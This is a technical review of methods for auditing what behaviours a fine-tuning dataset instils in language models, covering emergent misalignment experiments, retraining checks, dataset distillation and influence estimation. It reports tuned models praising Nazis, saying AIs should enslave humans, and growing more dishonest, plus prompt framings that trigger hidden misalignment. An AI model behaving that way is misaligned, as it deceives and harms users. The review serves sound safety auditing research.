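# Auditing what behaviours a fine-tuning dataset instils: dataset distillation, influence estimation and related methods

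## What does it mean for training data to instil a behaviour?

Auditing a fine-tuning dataset means trying to find out which behaviours a language model learns from it. Before releasing a model, developers usually follow its first, general training on huge amounts of text with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller collection of prompts and responses. They do this so that the model answers politely, keeps to a company's rules or handles a specialised job. Fine-tuning can also change the model in ways that nobody planned and that are not obvious from reading the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business-skills dataset Anthropic used for its model Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after the model's release, to have increased dishonesty.

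Auditors can use four families of methods. Dataset distillation compresses a dataset into a few synthetic examples that train a model to nearly the same result, and an auditor could read these instead of the original thousands. Training data attribution, of which influence estimation is the best-known kind, scores each training example by its contribution to a given behaviour. Activation-based methods measure how the data affects a model's internal computations. Finally, a person or another language model can read the data and predict its effects.

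The word "distillation" has two meanings in machine learning. Dataset distillation makes a small dataset out of a large one. Teacher-student distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to make the student resemble the teacher. The set of outputs can be any size. The second meaning matters here mainly because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that contains no mention of the trait.

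### Fine-tuning, step by step

For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data consists of prompts *x*, each with a response *y*, and the training program adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives those responses a higher probability. The quantity it pushes down is the loss:

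$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is large when the model gave the next token of the response a low probability, and zero when it predicted that token with certainty. The sum usually covers only the response, as in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), so the model is not trained to write the prompts.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The procedure does not refer to topics or values. Any change to the weights that makes the training responses more probable lowers the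 loss, and the model uses the same weights to answer every other prompt.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so most experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their scaled product to *W*. If *W* is 5,120 × 5,120 and the rank (the shorter dimension of *B* and *A*) is 32, LoRA trains 327,680 numbers instead of about 26 million.

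Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, with one vector per token at each layer. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model used in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), has 48 layers, and each vector has 5,120 entries. Training changes the weights, which changes the activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues ran prompts through models before and after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences pointed in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts, roughly as one would expect if the same weights serve both.

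### A behaviour is a rate

Language models draw their answers at random from the probabilities they compute, so one question can bring a harmless reply and, a moment later, a vicious one. It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a model "has" a behaviour. Researchers fix a set of test prompts, collect several answers to each, and count:

$$r_B(M) = \frac{\text{answers of model } M \text{ that show behaviour } B}{\text{all answers of } M \text{ to the test prompts for } B}$$

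An LLM judge, a second language model with a written rubric, usually does the counting. In the most common protocol, which Nadaf also follows, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, freedom from harmful intent or advice) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

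A rate after training means little without the rate before. Ye and colleagues say that a dataset elicits a behaviour only when the tuned model's score lies above the 95% confidence interval of the untuned model's. Domingues and colleagues go on to divide the change by the room that was left for it:

$$\Delta_B = \frac{r_B(M') - r_B(M)}{1 - r_B(M)}$$

where *M′* is the tuned model. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 then counts as 0.5 and a rise from 0 to 0.20 as 0.2, although the raw difference is the same. Neither convention is wrong, but figures from studies that use different ones do not compare.

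### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues made the subject urgent in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as trained, but it also responded to questions unrelated to code by praising Nazis, recommending electrocution as a cure for boredom and declaring that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the rate for GPT-4o without the insecure code was close to zero, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The selection had eight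 questions and the larger set 48, so the choice of test questions alone changed the rate more than threefold.

The controls matter more than the headline rate. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the controls. One dataset kept the users' requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure code word for word but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. All three datasets are about programming, and the second control has the same responses as the harmful dataset, so an auditor who sorted the datasets by topic or read only the responses could not have told those two apart.

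A third comparison was with a "jailbroken" model, one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the insecure-code model refused such requests far more often than the jailbroken one, but still did worse on several tests of misalignment. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a replication with the same data and settings, proposes instead that fine-tuning merely broke the controls that developers had added to a text predictor. If that fully explained the effect, one would expect the jailbroken model to do at least as badly on those tests.

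Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, for a misalignment score of 7%, but showed no general misalignment until they fine-tuned it on wrong advice. They repeated the main experiment outside programming, with 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect answers to the same questions. Incorrect advice caused broad misalignment in every domain, and correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so reading the data may not reveal the problem.

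### The auditor's question

Training a starting model *M* on a dataset *D* with a recipe *R* (the method, learning rate, number of epochs and random seed) yields a new model *R(M, D)*. The auditor wants to know for which behaviours *B* the rate *r_B(R(M, D))* will differ from *r_B(M)*, and by how much. Much of the literature holds the recipe fixed and drops it from the notation, which makes it easy to speak of what a dataset "does", although a dataset has an effect only in combination with a particular *M* and *R*.

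The largest comparison so far shows how much the result depends on *M*. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same thirteen datasets with a single recipe. The shift in behaviour, averaged over datasets and eight kinds of misbehaviour, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture in which LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, so its near-zero shift may be due more to this pairing of model and recipe than to any robustness of the model.

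The result of the classic control also depends on the model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the original code datasets, the insecure versions gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the order in GPT-4o.

The training recipe also affects the result. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average misalignment rate of 33.5% after three epochs of supervised fine-tuning and 42.2% after three epochs of another training method. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so a dataset can look mild simply because training stopped early. The effect of the recipe also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found that prior safety training made no real difference under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning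 (training on a score for each answer instead of on written answers) models without prior safety training became markedly more misaligned.

The format of training data, as well as its content, affects the behaviour it instils. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as conversational advice to write that code. The code format produced less misalignment than the advice format for every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average.

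However, Ye and colleagues found that unexpected side effects often appear across different models. They built 6,575 datasets with such effects, all identified by training one small model, and then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. In 72% of cases the side effect appeared in all five, and they conclude that such effects are largely properties of the data. That seems broadly right, and forecasting from data would be hopeless otherwise. But they counted a side effect as present when its rate was significantly above the model's own base rate, which establishes the direction of the change but not its size. The share also fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess from reading them, which are the ones where an auditor most needs help.

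Even with *M*, *D* and *R* settled, the answer depends on the test prompts, so a clean result covers only the prompts that were tried. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and, as before, found that close to 0% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Domingues and colleagues found that, across their eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, but discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on their scale.

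### Forecasting and explaining

An auditor can examine a dataset's effects before or after training. Before training, the auditor has only the dataset and the starting model, and must forecast which behaviours will become more or less frequent. The auditor may not know which behaviours to consider. After training, someone has noticed that the tuned model flatters or lies, and the auditor must explain which part of the data is responsible. This is easier in one respect, since the behaviour is known and the auditor can use the tuned model's weights and answers. It is too late to prevent the behaviour in that run, but the explanation can guide the next one.

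Both tasks arise for the whole dataset and for single examples. A developer deciding whether to use a purchased dataset needs a verdict on all of it, while one who wants to clean it needs a score for each row. The verdict on the whole dataset may not be the sum of the verdicts on its rows. The Decoder reports that in the original experiment, 500 distinct examples of insecure code had little effect, while 6,000 had a strong one. Inspecting a single row would not show whether a dataset contains enough such examples to have a strong effect.

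### Retraining as the test

A claim that certain examples caused a behaviour is a claim about what would have happened without them. The direct way to test it is a retraining check, which involves changing the dataset as the audit method suggests, training the same starting model with the same recipe, and measuring whether the behaviour rate changes. A fair check also removes an equal number of random examples in a separate run, because a smaller dataset might change the rate by itself.

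One run of each is not enough, because the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples are random, and two runs on identical data can produce different models. Ye and colleagues report that some of their datasets did not produce the side effect again on retraining. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) therefore train twelve models for every filtered dataset, using four initialisations and three orderings of the data. They also find that the most important examples differ between models, so a successful check on one model does not justify deleting the same examples for another.

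The result of a retraining check also depends on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation and retrained GPT-4o. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. With an instruction to answer in the form of a Python string, it was 25.0%. A check that used only the standard questions would have wrongly suggested that dilution had solved the problem.

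Even so, retraining remains the standard of proof, because every other method estimates what retraining measures. But it takes a lot of computing power. Testing each of 6,000 examples by leaving it out, with twelve runs per example, would take 72,000 fine-tuning runs, and there are about 18 million pairs to test. Tests on this scale are more feasible with small models and datasets. Ye and colleagues' transfer test alone took nearly 33,000 runs, on models of 1 to 14 billion weights with about 150 examples per dataset. Larger models limit the number of runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five random seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion weights but only one at 70 billion, for lack of computing power, and Domingues and colleagues could run only one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset. In practice, an auditor uses a method that needs less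 computation to choose which few changes to the data to test by retraining.

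## How does dataset distillation work on text?

Researchers developed dataset distillation mainly to train models with less compute, and nearly all of them measure success by test accuracy. The next section discusses whether an auditor can learn anything by reading the synthetic examples.

### Two nested optimisations

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, introduced the idea with images. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. They held the starting weights θ₀ fixed and adjusted the data, treating every pixel of a few synthetic images as a number to optimise. Let *L_D* be the average loss on the real dataset *D*, and *L_S* the average loss on the synthetic set *S*. One training step on *S* with learning rate η moves the weights to θ₀ − η∇*L_S*(θ₀), and the aim is to choose *S* and η so that the new weights do well on the real data:

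$$\min_{S,\,\eta}\; L_D\big(\theta_0 - \eta \nabla L_S(\theta_0)\big)$$

The inner problem is to train a model on *S*, and the outer problem is to improve *S* according to how that model performs on *D*. The program takes a training step on the synthetic images, measures the loss on a batch of real ones, and traces that loss back through the training step to find the direction in which to change each pixel. It then changes the pixels and repeats the process.

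On MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, ten synthetic images raised a small network's accuracy from 13% to 94%, compared with 99% for the full dataset. The ten images looked like noise and worked only from the exact starting weights used to make them. Wang and colleagues explain that such images encode the starting weights as well as the data. When they optimised for many random starting points instead, the images showed recognisable features of their categories, but 100 of them gave only 79.5% on MNIST, little better than the 77.1% from simple averages of real images. Fine-tuning begins from one known model, which is closer to the case with fixed starting weights, so one would expect distillation to compress a fine-tuning dataset well but produce examples that are hard to read.

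The method needs a lot of computation when the inner training has many steps, because the program must trace the loss back through all of them. Later methods replace the outer problem with a target that is easier to compute.

### Gradient matching

If training on *S* and training on *D* follow the same path through the space of possible weights, they end at the same model. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, start from this observation. The gradient determines each step of the path, so they ask only that the two gradients agree at each point along the way:

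$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t} d\big(\nabla L_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla L_D(\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here *d* measures the distance between gradients, and the expectation averages over random starting weights. The program computes both gradients at the current weights, changes the synthetic examples to bring the gradients closer, trains the network a little further on the synthetic set, and repeats. It doesn't have to backpropagate through earlier training steps, which saves time and memory.

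A small example makes clear how much such a match settles. Take the model *y = wx*, which has a single weight *w*, and three real points: (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 4). With the squared loss ½(*wx − y*)², each point has the gradient *wx² − xy*. The average over the three points is

$$\nabla L_D(w) = \tfrac{14}{3}\,w - 6$$

At *w* = 0 this equals −6. A single synthetic point (*x*, *y*) has the gradient −*xy* there, so any point with *xy* = 6 matches the real data's gradient exactly, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6). Matching the gradient at one step therefore does not determine the content of the synthetic example. Someone who read (1, 6) as a summary of the data would conclude that *y* is six times *x*, but the line that best fits the real points has a slope of 9/7, or about 1.29.

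Matching at every value of *w* is much stricter because it also requires *x²* = 14/3. To two decimal places, that leaves only (2.16, 2.78) and its mirror image (−2.16, −2.78). Training on either point follows exactly the same path as training on the real data and ends at the right slope. The mirror image has a negative input, although all the real inputs are positive. Neither point is in the data, so even a perfect distillation can consist of an invented example.

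One synthetic point is enough here because the model has one weight. For linear regression with many inputs, Wang and colleagues proved that a synthetic set needs at least as many points as the model has inputs for one training step to reach the best solution from any starting weights.

### Trajectory matching

Small mismatches between gradients can add up over a training run. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves *w* from 0 to 0.6 for the real data and for every synthetic point with *xy* = 6. After the second step, *w* is 0.92 for the real data, 0.96 for (2, 3) and 1.14 for (1, 6).

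Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore compare weights after several steps. They first train many networks on the real data and save the weights at regular intervals; each saved sequence is an "expert trajectory". To improve the synthetic set, they pick a saved point θ*ₜ at random, copy its weights into a "student" network and train the student for *N* steps on synthetic data. They then compare the student's weights with those that the expert reached after *M* steps on real data, where *M* is usually much larger than *N*:

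$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two end points. The denominator is the squared distance the expert travelled, so that late stretches of training, when the weights move little, still contribute to the loss. The program backpropagates this loss through the student's *N* steps and adjusts the synthetic examples.

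In the small example, two steps from *w* = 0 give a loss of 0.002 for (2, 3) and 0.057 for (1, 6), so trajectory matching separates two points that gradient matching at *w* = 0 could not. It still does not determine a unique point, since (1, 4.84) takes a different first step and also lands on 0.92. Sampling many starting points along the trajectory narrows the choice further. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, trajectory matching reached 46.3% accuracy with one synthetic image per category, compared with 36.1% for the best earlier method and about 85% for the full dataset.

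### Why text is harder than images

Tokens are discrete, so a program cannot change a word by a small amount the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. But a language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. A program can adjust these vectors by small amounts, although the result will usually not match the embedding of any token.

The simplest solution is to train directly on the optimised vectors. This compresses the dataset well, but people cannot read the vectors, and a model with a different embedding table cannot use them. Replacing each vector with the nearest token gives words, but makes the data much less useful for training. *DiLM* (Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an earlier embedding method, using the language model BERT and SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Five synthetic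 examples per class gave 89.6% accuracy as vectors, close to the 92.7% from all 67,300 real reviews. After conversion to the nearest words, accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than chance, because the information that had trained the model depended on the vectors' exact values.

DiLM itself avoids optimising text directly. Maekawa and colleagues train a generator, a small GPT-2 language model, to write the synthetic examples. The generator first learns to imitate the real dataset. It then writes batches of examples, and the program computes the gradient that each batch would produce in BERT. The text cannot change by small amounts, but the generator's probability of writing it can. Each example *sᵢ* therefore enters the synthetic loss with a weight proportional to that probability:

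$$L_S = \sum_i a_i\, \ell(s_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{p_\phi(s_i)}{\sum_j p_\phi(s_j)}$$

Here ℓ is BERT's loss on one example and φ are the generator's weights. Training makes the generator more likely to produce examples like a given one if giving that example more weight would bring the synthetic gradient closer to the real one. After training, the generator produces 100 times as many examples as needed, and a clustering method selects a varied subset.

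The text DiLM generates is readable and can train other models, but much of the compression is lost. With 20 examples per class, DiLM scored 80.3% on SST-2, while real reviews chosen by the same clustering method scored 79.8%. On MNLI, where the model must judge how two sentences relate, DiLM scored 48.7% and the real examples 45.3%, compared with 86.7% for the full dataset. The generator can also reproduce memorised real examples, which is a drawback for privacy but hardly a problem for an auditor.

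### GRADMM

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, extended the distillation of readable text to Microsoft's Phi, a language model with more than a billion parameters. Their method, GRADMM, searches for text whose gradient points in the same direction as that of the real data. It requires every vector in the synthetic text to be the embedding of an actual token. It also requires the text to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model gives each successive token a fairly high probability.

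Searching all possible token sequences is hopeless, so GRADMM uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for splitting a constrained problem into easier parts. It keeps two versions of the synthetic text: *X*, whose vectors can take any value, and *Z*, whose vectors must belong to tokens. With *f*(*X*) for the mismatch between gradients, the function to minimise over *X* and *Z* is

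$$f(X) + \langle \Lambda,\, X - Z\rangle + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert X - Z\rVert^2$$

Each round has three steps. The program first adjusts *X* to reduce the mismatch while staying near *Z*. It then sets each vector of *Z* to a nearby token, chosen from the 200 most probable under the model given the preceding tokens. Finally, it updates Λ, a running record of the gap between *X* and *Z*, which pushes *X* harder toward *Z* wherever the gap persists. After 30 rounds, the program converts the vectors to text and discards examples that fit the wrong category or match the gradient badly.

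Restricting the method to probable tokens improved training as well as legibility. On SST-2, the full method reached 90.0%, while a version that took the nearest token reached 80.8% and produced a jumble of unrelated words. The readable examples don't always make sense. One synthetic review with a negative label contains the complaint that the action was "not impressive enough to keep me away from the action center".

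To reduce computation, GRADMM matches only the gradient of the model's last layer, and only at the weights the model has before fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues justify matching at this single point with a bound. If the gradients differ by at most ε at the start, training moves the weights by at most δ, and β limits how fast each gradient can change, then the gradients never differ by more than 2βδ + ε. The bound loosens as the weights move, so it is useful when fine-tuning is short. It also applies only to gradients, and the small example above showed that many different points can share the same gradient. GRADMM compares only the direction of the gradients, so with a single weight, every point with a positive *xy* would count as a perfect match at *w* = 0. A model with many weights imposes far more conditions, and requiring fluent text rules out more candidates, but neither ensures that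 the remaining text describes the data.

The table shows Phi's accuracy, in percent, after fine-tuning on GRADMM's examples or on real ones. "Best real" is the best result from three ways of choosing the same number of real examples, one of which is random.

| Dataset | Before tuning | GRADMM, 5 | Best real, 5 | GRADMM, 100 | Best real, 100 | Random real, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.6 | 87.0 | 76.6 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
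| Tweet emotions | 43.7 | 84.2 | 56.5 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 96.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.8 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.4 |

GRADMM is far ahead with five examples, but its advantage is under one point with 100 (a maximum, since filtering left 68 on SST-2). On tweet emotions, the synthetic set still scores ten points below 1,000 real examples, so it lacks something that the larger sample contains.

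Nguyen and colleagues also used 20 of Phi's synthetic examples to fine-tune two other models, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the synthetic text did best in three, tied with real examples in one and did worse than them in two. Distilled text can therefore be useful for fine-tuning a model other than the one that produced it, which is rarely possible with raw vectors.

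### Beyond classification

In *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distil chatbot fine-tuning data, which has long, varied responses instead of the few labels used in classification. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B with LoRA on 270,679 instructions and responses from four public collections and saved the weights as expert trajectories. They then selected 5% of the real examples and placed two learnable vectors in front of each. Trajectory matching adjusted only these vectors, so that six training steps on the selected examples would imitate a full epoch on the whole dataset. An extra penalty kept each vector close to some token's embedding, so the vectors could be converted to words for use in another model.

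The gains were small. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, OPT-1.3B scored 51.1% before fine-tuning, 54.0% after training on all the data, 52.4% with the selected 5%, and 52.7% with the learned prefixes added. Llama-2-7B, using prefixes converted to words, rose from 75.6% to 76.1% on the same test and from 49.7% to 49.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With all the data, it scored 79.0% and 51.1%. Most of the benefit thus came from the real examples. With a random 5% instead, the prefixes raised OPT's ARC-Easy score from 52.7% to 53.6% over three runs, which is better evidence that they contribute something. Preparing the data took about 64 hours on eight GPUs, and the final fine-tuning took 15 minutes. Prefixes of five vectors worked better than prefixes of two in one test, but ten vectors made the method fail badly.

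*Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, December 2025) reviewed eight methods, not including that of Yao and colleagues. Six had been limited to classification, and none distilled with a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the studies it describes are more relevant to auditing. One found that distilled classification data inherits the biases of the original. The other, UniDetox, generates text to which GPT-2 XL assigns a much higher probability than a toxic version of the same model does. Fine-tuning on this text made several models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, less toxic. This shows that a small amount of synthetic text can change a model's disposition, but UniDetox starts from a chosen behaviour and does not summarise an unknown dataset.

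Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, have since moved to models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and to tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. Their method, DASA, gives up on readable text and optimises embeddings. For each real reference example *i*, it computes ζᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. It then estimates *uᵢ*(*S*), the change in those activations that a training step on the synthetic data would cause, and minimises the predicted change in the real loss:

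$$\min_S\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i^{\top} u_i(S)$$

This is close to the original two-level objective, but with a linear approximation in place of the training step. Using 200 sequences taken from general web text, DASA raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 82.1% to 85.3%, while the unmodified sequences raised it to 84.1%. DASA also beat GRADMM in 35 of 36 comparisons at this size, although that version of GRADMM left out the conversion to readable text. Most of these results come from single runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did three runs per setting in six settings, and real text still did better in two of them.

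Converting one optimised sample to its nearest tokens produced word fragments in several scripts, with bits of the original maths problem still visible. But DASA optimises only the inputs, and the model still learns to predict the tokens of the original text, so the training signal is less strange than the sample looks. The synthetic set was as large as the real set it was compared with, so the experiment tests whether training data must be readable more than it tests compression.

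### Influence matching

Gradient and trajectory matching both imitate the process of training. In 2026 Tan, Wang and colleagues, in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, objected that a synthetic set can imitate the process well and still produce a worse model. They aim at the outcome instead, and in doing so connect distillation to influence estimation. They define the influence of a set of examples as the change in the final weights that results from adding the set to the training data or removing it. For an added set *S* and a removed set *Z*,

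$$I_{+S} = \theta^*_{D+S} - \theta^*_D, \qquad I_{-Z} = \theta^*_{D-Z} - \theta^*_D$$

where θ* stands for the weights at the end of training. A good synthetic set should make up for the loss of the entire real dataset, so they choose *S* to minimise the size of *I*₋D + *I*₊S.

Computing these changes exactly would require retraining the model, so researchers estimate them. The usual estimates, influence functions, involve inverting a huge matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Tan and colleagues avoid this inversion by saving checkpoints of the weights during one training run on the real data, then combining the gradients and curvature at a sample of those checkpoints. The resulting estimate varies smoothly with the synthetic examples, so a program can use it to improve them step by step. Auditors normally use influence estimates to rank existing examples, but this method uses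 them to construct new ones.

With 50 synthetic images per category on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, influence matching reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the best trajectory method tested. The theoretical limit on its estimation error grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of training steps, so such results are better evidence for the method than the limit is. The paper tests the method on images and on pairs of images and captions, but not on fine-tuning a language model. During optimisation, the synthetic images first became more realistic and then noisier, while the accuracy of the models trained on them continued to improve.

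## Do distilled examples reveal what a dataset teaches?

No published study appears to have distilled a fine-tuning dataset and then identified an unsafe disposition by reading the result. The obvious experiment would be to distil the insecure-code dataset, show the few synthetic examples to readers who do not know their source, and ask how a model trained on that data would behave. For a fair comparison, other readers would see the same number of real examples picked at random, since these require no distillation. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from distilled images and from comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning.

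### Distilled images and misleading backgrounds

The clearest case of a distilled set that revealed something comes from vision. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) trains a linear classifier to sort the outputs of large vision models into categories while the models' weights stay fixed. The method optimises one synthetic image per category so that the synthetic images give the classifier a gradient in nearly the same direction as real photographs do. With DINO-v2, one of four vision models tested, the classifier reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories after training on one synthetic image of each, compared with 83.0% after training on all 1.3 million photographs.

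They then distilled Spawrious, a dataset designed to mislead classifiers. Its training photographs show four breeds of dog, each in its own setting, with bulldogs in forests and corgis in deserts. The test photographs swap the settings. After training on the full dataset, the classifier on DINO-v2 got 78.1% of the test photographs right, while the classifier on MoCo-v3, another vision model, got 35.8%. Guessing would get 25%. The images distilled with DINO-v2 showed recognisable dogs, but in those distilled with MoCo-v3, only the backgrounds were recognisable. Someone who saw the MoCo-v3 images could have guessed, without running the test, that the classifier would learn to distinguish the backgrounds.

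This is close to what an auditor wants, and it could be a forecast, because the method needs only the dataset and the starting model. But Cazenavette and colleagues knew about the backgrounds before they looked, and they did not test whether someone who didn't know about them would reach the same diagnosis. Both sets of images also came from the same photographs, so the difference between them is due to the vision models. A distilled set therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, and an auditor would have to make a new one for each model.

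The images were legible largely because of extra constraints. Cazenavette and colleagues built each image up from coarse to fine resolution instead of adjusting its pixels directly. Without this step, fine-grained patterns filled the images and made them much less coherent, yet average accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. The objective rewarded images for being useful in training, which depended little on whether a person could see what they showed.

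In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results. They studied 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images from each of four distillation methods, including gradient and trajectory matching, and learned little from looking at them. They then trained networks on the images and compared the predictions with those of networks of similar accuracy trained on real data, either on a small random subset or on the whole dataset but stopped early. For all four methods, the predictions agreed more with those of the early-stopped networks. They also trained a network on real photographs for 300 steps. Its accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test photographs kept rising.

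If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a distilled set will mostly show what a model learns first. Such a set would be a poor guide to emergent misalignment, which grew as the training loss fell in most of the runs by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' result may not carry over to fine-tuning, because they trained small networks from scratch and fine-tuning starts from a capable model. But GRADMM, the method that produces readable text for a language model, matches gradients only at the starting weights, so its examples will mostly reflect early learning either way.

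Distilled images also made poor substitutes for real ones outside the setting they were optimised for. Adding 2 to 50 real photographs per category to ten distilled images sometimes lowered accuracy. For one method, restricting the pixels to the normal range of brightness cut accuracy from 58% to 44%. An auditor who mixed distilled examples with ordinary data for a retraining check could easily get a misleading result.

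Yang and colleagues interpreted single distilled images by leaving out each one in turn, retraining the network, and recording which real test photographs it then handled worse. Removing one image worsened performance on yellow cars, and removing another worsened performance on cars in parking lots. Visual resemblance was a very weak guide to these effects. The same procedure would be practical for a distilled text dataset, because 100 examples need only about 100 short training runs. However, the auditor would learn from the retrained models' answers rather than from reading the examples.

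### Text that a fine-tuned model prefers

The nearest equivalent for language models starts after fine-tuning. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *What's New in My Data?*, suppose that an auditor has a model from before and after fine-tuning but cannot inspect the data, perhaps because it consists of medical records. Their method, contrastive generative exploration (CGE), generates text *x* that the tuned model, with weights θ_f, finds much more probable than the original model with weights θ₀:

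$$s(x) = \log p_{\theta_f}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

On its own, this score favours gibberish, because the ratio between a token's probabilities in the two models can be large even when both probabilities are very low. CGE therefore considers only tokens that are at least 1% as probable as the tuned model's most probable token at that point.

CGE is closely related to dataset distillation. If fine-tuning moved the weights only a little, then

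$$s(x) \approx (\theta_f - \theta_0)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which a training step on *x* would move the original weights, so text scores highly if it would move the model in the direction that fine-tuning did. This amounts to gradient matching with the whole change in weights as the target, but the program does not need to optimise the text through a training step, and the output is readable from the start.

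Isonuma and Titov tested CGE on OpenLLaMA-3B. One dataset contained 190,000 passages, 90% from the model's original training data and 1% from each of ten non-English languages. Another had 100,000 passages, of which 100 were toxic, ten about each of ten minority groups. They generated 100 texts with each method and had a language model classify them. In the table, detection is the percentage of texts that showed the new content, and coverage is the percentage of the ten languages or groups appearing at least once. The iterative version of CGE trains the original model on each generated text before producing the next, so similar text no longer scores highly.

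| Method | Languages: detection | Languages: coverage | Toxic text: detection | Toxic text: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the tuned model | 28 | 65 | 33 | 93 |
| CGE | 99 | 55 | 78 | 75 |
| Iterative CGE | 18 | 82 | 35 | 83 |

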